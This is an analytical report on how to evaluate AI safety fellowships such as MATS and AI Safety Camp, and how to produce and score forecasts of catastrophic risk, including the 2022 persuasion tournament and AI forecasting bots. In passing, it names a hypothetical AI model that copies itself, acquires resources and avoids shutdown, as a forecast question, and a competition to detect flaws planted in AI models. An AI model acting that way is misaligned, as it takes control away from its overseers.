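A matched comparison pairs each participant with someone of similar education, experience and interests who did not take part. It assumes that the evaluator has matched people on everything that affects their careers. Matching can easily miss motivation, since two people with the same degree can differ greatly in how much they want to work on AI safety. Comparing how much each group changes over time removes the effect of fixed differences between them, but participants may already have been moving towards the field faster than the comparison group. Even with a control group, a programme's effect can remain uncertain. Future Academy, a fellowship that included career coaching, had one, but its organisers worried that their conclusions could easily change within six months.

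Near-miss applicants make a better comparison, because they also wanted to join and the selectors thought almost as well of them. This comparison assumes that people just above and just below the admission cutoff had similar prospects, and MATS's data give that some support. MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows in three cohorts. A coding test predicted who got in, but not how highly mentors rated them. Mentors rated only the people MATS admitted, so applications are probably more informative about the whole pool, but selection near the cutoff looks fairly noisy.

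For its summer 2026 programme, MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more applicants on a waiting list. An evaluator could compare the two groups' jobs in late 2027. This comparison would overstate the programme's effect if the applicants who got offers were more able to begin with, or if rejection drove out people who would have stayed in the field had the programme never existed. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* warns that rejection can discourage people in this way, and that many organisations don't tell near misses how close they came.

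Near misses may also join a later cohort or a rival programme, which would make the original programme look less useful. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. In Christopher Clay's dataset of fellowship alumni, 139 of 647 had done at least one other fellowship. An evaluator should keep applicants in the group where the first decision put them and record any programme they attend afterwards. Moving successful reapplicants into the admitted group would leave only the less successful near misses for comparison.

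Regression discontinuity goes further by using every applicant's score. The evaluator plots later outcomes against scores, fits one line below the admission threshold and another above it, and measures the jump between them at the threshold. The lines account for stronger applicants' tendency to do better anyway. The design assumes that only admission changes at the threshold, and that selectors didn't raise their favourites' scores to get them over it. Researchers have used it to study early-career science grants and a start-up accelerator.

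Comparing applicants just above and below an admissions threshold works only if the threshold affects who gets in. At MATS, the main numerical cutoff decided which 600 or so applicants the mentors would consider. MATS found that mentors almost never ranked the lowest scorers in that group, so just clearing the cutoff gave an applicant little chance of a place. Some applicants also got past it by three other routes, as MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* explains. A jump in outcomes at that score would therefore reveal little about the fellowship. An evaluator would do better to use the mentors' rankings and compare people on either side of each mentor's last offer.

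Random admission gives the strongest evidence, because chance decides who gets in. A programme can use a lottery for only some of its places. One with 60 places could admit its 40 favourites, then draw lots for the other 20 among the next 40 applicants. If mentors can hardly judge which of these applicants are better, they lose little by leaving the choice to chance, which answers much of Kidd's objection. Applicants should know about the lottery before they apply.

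Even a randomised trial can make displacement look like growth. Suppose that, without the programme, 36 of 60 fellows and 36 of 60 rejected applicants would have found jobs in the field. If the fellows then win six jobs that rejected applicants would have had, 42 fellows and 30 rejected applicants end up in the field. The trial shows a gap of 20 percentage points, even though the field is no larger. Evaluators therefore also need to follow people outside the programme. Malengo, which helps Ugandan students study in Germany, has done something similar in a randomised trial that also measured effects on the students' siblings and friends in Uganda.

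Comparisons near the threshold are weak evidence of a programme's effect on its best participants. Someone who works with ML4Good estimated that the top three participants in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That is plausible, but a small boost to an outstanding researcher may still be more valuable than an extra recruit of average ability. Thomas-Walters accepts that a threshold comparison is more useful for deciding whether to expand a programme from 60 places to 70 than for deciding whether to run it at all.

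### A worked example

Suppose a programme costs $3 million and admits 60 fellows. Eighteen months after the admission decisions, 42 of the fellows (70%) work full-time in the field, as do 30 of 60 applicants (50%) who narrowly missed admission. This comparison suggests that 30 of the 42 fellows would be working in the field without the programme.

| What the funder counts | Number | Cost each |
|---|---|---|
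| Fellows working in the field | 42 | $71,000 |
| People added, judging by the near misses | 12 | $250,000 |
| People added, if half of those 12 roles would have been filled equally well | 6 | $500,000 |

Using only the placement rate puts the cost at $71,000 for each person added to the field, about a seventh of the $500,000 in the last row. Paying $500,000 might still be worthwhile for someone who does valuable work for ten years, but a funder who thinks the cost is $71,000 may turn down better uses of the money.

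With so few people, chance could account for much of the gap. The 95% confidence interval on the 20-point difference runs from roughly 3 to 37 points. Before allowing for displacement, that means the programme added between about 2 people, at $1.8 million each, and about 22, at $130,000 each. If the true difference is 20 points, a study of this size has only about a 60% chance of finding a statistically significant effect. An evaluator would need nearly 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points. A null result from one small programme is therefore poor evidence that the programme failed.

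Regression discontinuity needs even more people, because the evaluator has to estimate the slopes of the lines as well as the jump. If scores are spread evenly on each side of the threshold, it needs about four times as many people as a simple comparison to reach the same precision. With 60 people on each side, the interval in this example would run from −14 to 54 points. A lottery for 20 places among 40 people would give a margin of about 30 points either way after one round, and about 12 after six.

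Pooling results from several programmes would give a more precise estimate. If ten programmes had the same results as the one in the example, their combined interval would be about 15 to 25 points. The organisers would have to agree on what counts as working in the field and when to check. Funders could then tell whether this kind of programme adds people to the field, but not which of the ten were best, because the pooled result would be an average.

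Programmes collected application scores to choose participants, so they shouldn't simply reuse them for research. Thomas-Walters recommends asking past applicants for consent, or documenting a legitimate-interests assessment, which weighs the reason for using personal data against people's privacy. The analyst should work without names and report nothing about individuals. A checkbox on future application forms would make it easier to get consent. Past applicants with successful careers may be more willing to consent, so an evaluator who relies on consent should report how many agreed in each group.

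Much of the career data is already public, on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings. Whoever classifies the jobs should not know which people the programme admitted. The programme should also publish its definitions and analysis plan before anyone looks at the results. Otherwise it could run the comparison privately and release it only if the results were favourable.

### Counting research instead of people

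A headcount treats every recruit as equally valuable. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published models that measured field-building in quality-adjusted research years instead. One such year is 2,000 hours of present-day work by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI models resist inputs designed to fool them). The models estimate each participant's output over 60 years:

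*research years = S × A × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) × r(t) × p(t) × d(t) × q(t) dt*

Here *S* is a weight for the type of researcher and *A* is ability relative to the average. At time *t*, *h* is the share of a full working year spent on research, *r* is the relevance of the topic, *p* is productivity relative to the person's peak, *d* is a discount for later work, and *q* is the chance that the person is still in AI. The benefit of a programme is the total with it minus the total without it.

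In the Center's simplest example, a $100,000 programme reaches 100 researchers and raises the relevance of their work from 0 to 0.01 for 60 years. With every other factor set to 1, each researcher adds 0.6 research years. The programme adds 60, or 600 per $1 million. The full models gave these results in 2023:

| Programme | Cost | Research years added | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at a machine learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
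| Workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Competition to detect hidden flaws planted in AI models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One talented scientist, funded for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |

In the model, the social event is 74 times as cost-effective as the competition. At about $15 a head, it would have had roughly 350 guests, which puts the estimated benefit at about five months of an average scientist's work per guest. This estimate depends largely on the assumption that guests would shift their research very slightly towards safety for many years. One professor also counts as ten scientists. Nobody had measured the shift, which would be too small for an ordinary survey to detect. If there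 was no shift, the event achieved almost nothing by this measure.

Judgements about a topic's relevance matter just as much. The Center rated the competition's topic as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. A hypothetical competition with $15,000 less in prizes, on a topic rated as 100 times as relevant, scored 9,900 per $1 million instead of 390.

The choice between students and professionals depends heavily on the discount rate. The Center treated research as 20% less valuable for each year of delay, so one research year now was worth about six in eight years' time, when a student might be finishing a doctorate. If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, one research year now would be worth only about 0.23 in eight years' time. The student's later work is about 26 times more valuable under the second assumption than under the first.

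The Center described its inputs as first-pass guesses and meant the models to support decisions, not make them. A range from 19 to 29,000 reflects those guesses at least as much as any observed difference between programmes. The models are most useful for showing which guess matters most. For the social event, that would mean checking whether guests' research topics changed more over the following year than those of similar researchers who stayed away. The unit also assigns no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists, so it can't fairly compare a research fellowship with a policy one.

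### The assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp, which puts people interested in the subject into small research teams, was the only programme in the 2026 audit that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Holton and Yagudin (2024) carried out the assessment for the consultancy Arb Research. The camp's organisers paid Arb $10,000, and Arb's directors, including Yagudin, are alumni of the camp. The assessment discloses this connection.

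To avoid relying on a survey, Arb looked up 101 participants from three camps that ran online. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI before the camp but had at least one publication afterwards, not counting their camp project or its follow-ups. Arb then removed those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field. That left 8, or 7.9% of the 101, whose careers the camp had plausibly redirected.

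Arb also surveyed past participants, and the results show how much non-response can matter. Of the 24 people who answered, 4 (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. But about nine in ten did not answer. If the camp was pivotal for none of them, the true rate was 4 in 249, or 1.6%. Holton estimated the rate at 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence. For a camp of about 100 people with a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, that is $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher.

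This looks much cheaper than the $250,000 in the worked example, but one publication is a looser test than a full-time job after 18 months. With only 8 cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 4% to 15%. Arb also had no comparison group, and acknowledged that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, some of whom would have published anyway. On the other hand, removing everyone with research experience may have excluded people the camp brought in. The cost estimate combines budgets proposed for future camps with a success rate from past ones. Arb did not assess the quality of the research.

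Converting the result into quality-adjusted research years adds further uncertainty, because the estimate can change greatly without any new evidence about the camp. Arb first assumed that each researcher costs $30,000 and does ten years of work, which gives 333 research years per $1 million. A commenter pointed out that, with the Center for AI Safety's discount rate, even an endless career is worth only five years. Arb then cut the estimate to about 75 by counting ten years as 4.5 and assuming that only half of the recruits become scientists. It said a three-year delay before they start would halve the figure again.

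AI Safety Camp has since reported that some participants in its tenth edition, in early 2025, published papers, received follow-up grants or moved into full-time AI safety work. An evaluator could now repeat Arb's search with more participants and include rejected applicants. But some alumni later went to MATS, so both programmes could claim to have recruited the same person.

### Measures for a whole field

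Counting everyone who works in the field avoids this double counting. If 80% of the 2,000 to 2,500 people expected to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026 took jobs in the field, that would be 1,600 to 2,000 people. Kidd puts the field at 2,000 to 4,000 full-time staff, so it would have to grow by 40% to 100% in a year, assuming nobody left. If employers' headcounts grow much less than that, many graduates must have attended several programmes, already worked in the field, or taken jobs that others would have had.

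Some of the data for such measures may already exist. The former director of the Student Experience Research Network, an American education group, told Nothmann and colleagues that the group had for years collected information about who gave and received money in its field, without treating it as a sign of progress. Opinions are easier to collect but less reliable. In the evaluation of the Heising-Simons Foundation's work on early mathematics, 79% of grantees surveyed agreed that the subject had become a higher priority for education research over the past decade, and 59% agreed that it had for public policy. They may be right, but their funding depended on the foundation's interest in the subject.

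The table gives some measures that a funder could track every year in any field.

| Measure | Encouraging result | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff, by role and seniority | Growth in the roles that were scarce | Employers have relabelled existing jobs |
| Time to fill a vacancy, and share of posts advertised again | Both fall in the roles that graduates enter | Employers have lowered their requirements |
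| Junior staff per experienced supervisor | Steady while the field grows | Supervisors have become managers and stopped doing research |
| Share of money from the largest funder | Falls while total funding rises | A second funder has arrived for unrelated reasons |
| Use of the field's research by companies and regulators | More rules and products rely on it | A recent accident has forced them to act |

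Nothmann and colleagues argue that no single funder can claim credit for changes across a whole field, and that funders should instead ask what they contributed. That is fair, but a field can also grow for reasons unrelated to its funders. Asking employers why a measure changed would help rule out some of the other explanations.

Vacancy records are especially useful for judging whether graduates are displacing other candidates. If research posts used to stay open for six months and now fill in two months with equally good people, graduates are probably supplying something employers lacked. If the posts always filled within two weeks with good people, displacement is more likely.

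## Producing forecasts of catastrophic risk

A forecast of a near event is easier to evaluate than a training programme, because nobody has to work out what would have happened otherwise. The forecaster states a probability, the event happens or doesn't, and a formula scores the probability against the outcome. This works well for next year's inflation but not for human extinction, so people who forecast catastrophic risk have had to look for other ways to tell good forecasts from bad ones.

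### From a question to a number

Nobody can score a forecast of "a terrible pandemic", because people could still argue afterwards about whether one had happened. Clancy quotes a better question from a 2022 tournament: what is the probability that, by the end of 2030, 2050 or 2100, a genetically engineered pathogen will kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period? The threshold and deadlines leave less to argue about, though investigators might still disagree about whether the pathogen was engineered.

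The way a question defines advanced AI can change the forecast date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Framing the same definition differently can shift such estimates by another 10 to 15 years.

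Organisers then have to choose forecasters. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts that in the 1980s Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, which made him wonder what the word "expert" meant. Organisers can choose people for their past accuracy instead of their credentials. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, expected such people to forecast more accurately than specialists, but suspected that specialists would be better at choosing which warning signs to watch.

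Very small probabilities are hard to elicit. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. Replying to a comment about this on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an institute employee said that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible, but the institute had not tested them. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest asking forecasters instead for the death toll that they think has a 25%, 1% or 0.1% chance of occurring. Organisers can also check answers for contradictions, since some people give a lower probability to a war anywhere in the world than to a war in one particular region.

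Prediction markets can also produce probabilities, since the price of a bet reflects what traders believe. But a trader who bets on human extinction can't be paid if it happens. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock prefer polls to markets, partly because Atanasov's earlier research found polls more accurate on questions lasting months or years.

The last step is to combine the forecasts. Suppose five forecasters put the risk of some catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 30%. The median is 1% and the mean is 7.3%. The median is a good summary of what a typical forecaster believes, and one extreme forecast can't distort it. But if each of the five is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct estimate, and a funder who uses the median will underestimate the risk sevenfold. Organisers should therefore publish the full range of forecasts.

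### Scoring the answer

The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a question with two possible outcomes, it is

*Brier score = 2 × (1 − p)²*

where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, the score is 2 × 0.2² = 0.08. If it doesn't happen, the forecaster gave only 20% to the actual outcome, and the score is 2 × 0.8² = 1.28. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. Many organisations leave out the factor of two, which halves every score.

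The rule rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.32. Exaggerating to 100% gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.40, which is worse.

However, the Brier score hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. If a disaster strikes, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 1.96, and one who gave it a one-in-a-million chance scores 2.00, although the second made a far bigger mistake. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock therefore favour a logarithmic score, ln(*p*), for existential risk. It gives the two forecasters −4.6 and −13.8, and gives minus infinity to anyone who called the disaster impossible.

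Some researchers want a scoring rule that penalizes underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates, because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock oppose this with good reason. Forecasters would score best by exaggerating, and the public would learn to discount their forecasts. Governments can still be as cautious as they like when deciding how to respond to forecasters' honest estimates.

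### Why this fails for extinction

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. Ten years then pass without one.

| | Forecast of 1% a year | Forecast of 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event within a century | 63% | 10% |
| Chance of a decade without it | 90.4% | 99.0% |
| Brier score for each quiet year | 0.0002 | 0.000002 |
| Funder's belief in the forecast after the decade, starting from 50% | 48% | 52% |

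The two forecasts imply very different levels of risk, but a decade without a catastrophe barely favours the lower one. It would take about 254 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favour it by ten to one. Brier scores barely distinguish the forecasts either, because both scores are close to perfect. A single question on which a forecaster said 80% and was right adds 400 times as much to a total Brier score as a year without a catastrophe adds to the first forecaster's.

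Organisers can test forecasts of rare events if they have enough such events to ask about. If someone gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance, about three should happen. The chance that none happens is 5% if the forecasts are right, and 74% if the true chance of each is 0.1%. Someone who did well on such a test would have shown skill with small probabilities, but might still know nothing about extinction.

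If extinction happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts of it. A score can be computed only if humanity survives, so a forecaster who cares only about the score should say 0%, whatever the true risk. Prizes for accuracy can't correct this. Even for milder outcomes, prizes due in 2100 would have little effect on anyone working today.

### What forecasters can score instead

Short-run indicators are the simplest substitute. Organisers pick events that should happen within a few years if a long-run danger is growing, and score forecasts of those events. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock give the example of AI causing great upheaval in office work by 2040, for which experts nominated three early warning signs in 2015. Each sign should correlate closely with the long-run outcome but not with the other signs, so that they don't all measure the same thing. But the correlation with the long-run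 outcome is a guess. A forecaster may be excellent at predicting AI benchmarks without knowing what they imply for human survival.

Conditional questions make that guess explicit. Forecasters estimate the long-run risk twice, once supposing that a nearer event happens and once supposing that it doesn't. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock measure how informative the nearer event is with an Evidence Ratio:

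*Evidence Ratio = |mean forecast if it happens − mean forecast if it doesn't| / (ε + average standard deviation)*

The standard deviation measures how much forecasters disagree within each case, and ε is a small constant. Suppose forecasters put the chance of nuclear war by 2050 at 6% on average if two nuclear powers exchange fire before 2028, and at 3% if they don't, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points in both cases. The ratio is about 2, because the 3-point gap between the averages is twice the standard deviation. If the nearer event is a baseball team winning the World Series, the ratio should be about zero, because the result tells forecasters almost nothing about the risk of nuclear war.

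A high ratio is of little use if the nearer event is very unlikely. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would change everyone's forecasts, but is extremely unlikely. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are much more likely, but would change forecasts only slightly. The best questions are about events between these two in both likelihood and effect on forecasts.

Forecasters can estimate a policy's effect in the same way, by giving the probability of a catastrophe with the policy and without it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose that they assume the policy takes effect at once, so that they don't also have to predict politics. But the policy will either be adopted or not, so nobody can ever score the estimated difference against what happens.

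The most unusual substitute is intersubjective accuracy, or how well people predict other people's forecasts. In a method called reciprocal scoring, organisers randomly split accurate forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. The teams learn within days how well they did, even on a question about 2100. Because neither team knows what the other will say, each does best by working out what a careful forecaster would conclude, which should be close to its own honest view. In 2021 tests on short-run questions, reciprocal forecasts were often as accurate as direct ones.

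The method depends on stopping the teams from colluding or settling on lazy answers such as round numbers. It also can't detect a mistake that everyone shares. Two teams of eminent physicists in 1890 might have predicted each other's views of the atom very well and still been wrong about the atom. Agreement between teams shows that an answer is stable among thoughtful people, but only the short-run tests give evidence that such answers are accurate.

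Forecasts of other people's opinions are also easy to misreport. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The first version gave the average expert's probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 as 23%. But the survey had asked respondents to predict what share of panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. Someone certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of panelists to call it rapid. The institute corrected the report after readers pointed out the mistake.

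### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute tried several of these ideas together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters and half were experts, mostly in AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons or climate change. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, where they discussed their reasons and revised their forecasts. The organisers then merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts to argue again. Finally, everyone saw what other groups had said and could revise their forecasts once more.

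The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030. They also rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts and for writing explanations that made others more accurate. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the work.

| Median forecast, by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (at least 10% of humanity dies within five years) | 20% | 9% |
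| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |
| Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity | 10.25% | 4% |
| Natural pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity | 8.14% | 3.62% |

The groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Superforecasters ranked the hazards in an unusual order, putting the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered pathogens. Toby Ord estimates that the risk from engineered pandemics is about 33 times that from nuclear war. A funder choosing between biosecurity and nuclear work would reach opposite conclusions from the two sources, although Ord's figures cover permanent collapse as well as extinction.

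People who gave high estimates for one hazard tended to give high estimates for the others. This suggests that many participants began with a general sense of how fragile the world is and applied it to each hazard. If so, a group's forecasts for AI, pandemics and nuclear war are not three separate pieces of evidence that the world is dangerous.

Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. That could be a reason to believe the lower estimates. But the pattern could also arise because people with extreme views overestimate how many others share them, in which case it is weak evidence about the risks themselves.

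The experts were not a representative sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often, at 51% compared with 19%. An expert who thinks extinction is a silly topic is unlikely to spend four months discussing it, so the experts' median forecasts may be higher than those of their professions as a whole.

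### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion with money at stake. Some participants blamed the format. One, commenting on the institute's announcement, recalled spending 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time the details were hard to remember. The same participant said that most teammates were identified only by anonymous usernames and that their notes looked hurried.

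The institute then tried a more intensive exercise on AI, which Ezra Karger, its research director, described to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Among the 22 participants, the concerned group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Each participant spent 50 to 100 hours on the exercise. In Karger's judgement the two groups came to understand each other's arguments, but they hardly converged, so poor engagement can't be the whole explanation for their disagreement.

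The organisers also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and might settle the dispute. Learning the answer to even the best question they found would narrow the 25-point gap by only about one point, on average. One candidate was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. If that happened, the sceptics would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. But they gave it only about a 1% chance, and if it didn't happen, they would lower their estimate to about 0.09%.

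The two groups agreed on more than their headline forecasts suggest. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically important fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would lead to one of a set of very bad outcomes, including extinction, within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their dispute is therefore about how soon AI might cause such outcomes.

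### The record since 2022

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the third percentile of participants.

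Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events, where such rules are hard to beat. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

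The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on both AI and climate technology, but they were closer to the truth only on AI. Superforecasters had given the outcomes on four measures of AI progress an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. On climate technology, experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

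The AI results may be only weak evidence in favor of the experts, because all four questions depended on how fast language models improved. If the four questions had been independent, the outcomes would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But one surprise could have produced all four outcomes, in which case they might be only two or three times as likely.

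Accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk. The superforecasters were not more accurate than the experts in this tournament, which weakens the case for preferring their 1% chance of extinction because of their better records elsewhere. The results don't favor the experts' 6% either, since none of the questions was about a catastrophe. A planner who needs a number should work through the decision with both 1% and 6% to see whether the choice changes.

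Later results on AI have been worse for superforecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, many of them from the institute's AI panel. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026, AI agents would complete software tasks that take a person three hours, with 80% reliability. The agents reached that level in April. Todd's own forecast, higher than most, was that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They scored 94% by September.

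Researchers in the field could also be badly wrong. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 of them was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. Most forecasters, however, correctly expected that AI would have had little effect on employment and economic output by now.

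Some forecasters predicted AI progress accurately or overestimated it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right. Its respondents expected more progress by the end of 2025 than Todd expected by the end of 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own well-known scenario of very rapid progress. They found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they predicted, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. Accuracy therefore depended greatly on the choice of forecasters, and a record in geopolitics was a poor guide to who would be right about AI.

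These errors matter for the catastrophe forecasts because much of the dispute about AI risk was about timing. Someone who gave a low risk by 2100 because they expected slow progress should now give a higher one. But the sceptics in the 2024 exercise already expected very capable AI this century. Their low estimate depended more on how long such systems would take to cause a disaster, and benchmarks provide little evidence about that. The 2022 tournament's figures for AI are out of date in any case, because it ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's AI panel provides newer figures. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the first time the institute repeated a question to the panel, about AI's impact on society by 2040. Repeating the question lets the institute track how panelists' views change.

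### Forecasts made by AI

AI has also become good at forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from the forecasting platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

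Results from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, are similar. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and uses another model to weigh their reasoning.

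ForecastBench's results should be read with caution. The institute last polled superforecasters in 2024 and has to extrapolate their scores. Many of the questions also come from prediction markets, and forecasters can see the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested, including the superforecasters' median, had clearly beaten that price. Parity on those questions may therefore show mainly that people and machines are equally good at copying the market price. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment complains that excited claims about AI benchmarks lose the nuance of the full reports, and argues for combining superforecasters with AI instead of choosing between them. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

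De Neufville has also changed position on language models, having written that they could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) thinks they are close. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, which may bias this judgment, but bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, including first, when the article appeared in August.

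Automated forecasts make the laborious substitutes practical. Suppose an organiser wants to know how a policy affects the risk of nuclear war, given three possible trigger events. Each trigger either happens or doesn't, which gives eight combinations, and each combination needs a forecast with the policy and one without it, or 16 in all. If each forecast takes 90 minutes, 50 people would need 1,200 hours in total to make all 16. A bot could do the work overnight, repeat it every week, and try hundreds of other triggers to see which ones matter. Organisers could also ask it the same question thousands of times, in odds and in percentages, to find out whether the wording changes its answers as much as it changed the public's.

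However, AI can't provide the outcomes needed to check long-range forecasts. An AI forecaster's score on next month's events is as poor a guide to the accuracy of its forecast for 2100 as a superforecaster's is, and perhaps poorer, because its training data contain the published estimates of Ord and of the 2022 tournament. If it gives a figure of 3%, that may only be an average of what people have already written.

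Reciprocal scoring is also less useful with bots, because two teams of models trained on much the same text would predict each other very well, including each other's mistakes. Adding more bots doesn't guarantee better forecasts either. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, far more than the ten best bots did.

A bot's maker may also have a stake in the answer. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. A company's model does not meet that standard when it is asked whether the company's products will cause a catastrophe. An organiser can at least ask models from several companies and compare their answers with those of people who work for none of them.

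## Judging forecasts by the decisions they change

Funders can judge a forecasting project by the decisions it changes as well as its accuracy, and decision theory has a standard way to estimate the value of those changes.

### The value of information

The value of information is the expected result of a decision made with a piece of information, minus the expected result of the same decision made without it. For a forecast that might redirect a budget, a rough version is

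*value = chance that the forecast redirects the budget × budget × average improvement*

Suppose a forecast has a 5% chance of redirecting a $10 million budget, and redirecting it adds value equal to 20% of the budget. The forecast has an expected value of 0.05 × $10 million × 0.2 = $100,000. A tournament that costs $500,000 must inform at least five such decisions to pay for itself.

| Chance of redirecting the budget | Value of the forecast | Decisions needed to cover $500,000 |
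|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $10,000 | 50 |
| 1% | $20,000 | 25 |
| 5% | $100,000 | 5 |
| 25% | $500,000 | 1 |

The average improvement has to include decisions that the forecasts made worse. If a quarter of redirected budgets do 20% worse instead of 20% better, the average improvement falls from 20% to 10%, and the tournament has to change ten decisions instead of five.

A forecast changes a yes-or-no decision only if it crosses a threshold. Suppose a health ministry could spend $10 million on protective equipment that would prevent $500 million of harm in a severe outbreak and would otherwise be useless. Buying it makes sense if the chance of an outbreak is above 2%. Officials think the chance is 1%, so they don't intend to buy. A forecast of 1.5% would be worth nothing to them, however accurate it was. A forecast of 4% would change their minds, and the equipment would then have an expected benefit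 of $20 million, or $10 million more than it costs. If there is a 5% chance that the forecast will be 4%, and it will otherwise be below 2%, commissioning it is worth $500,000.

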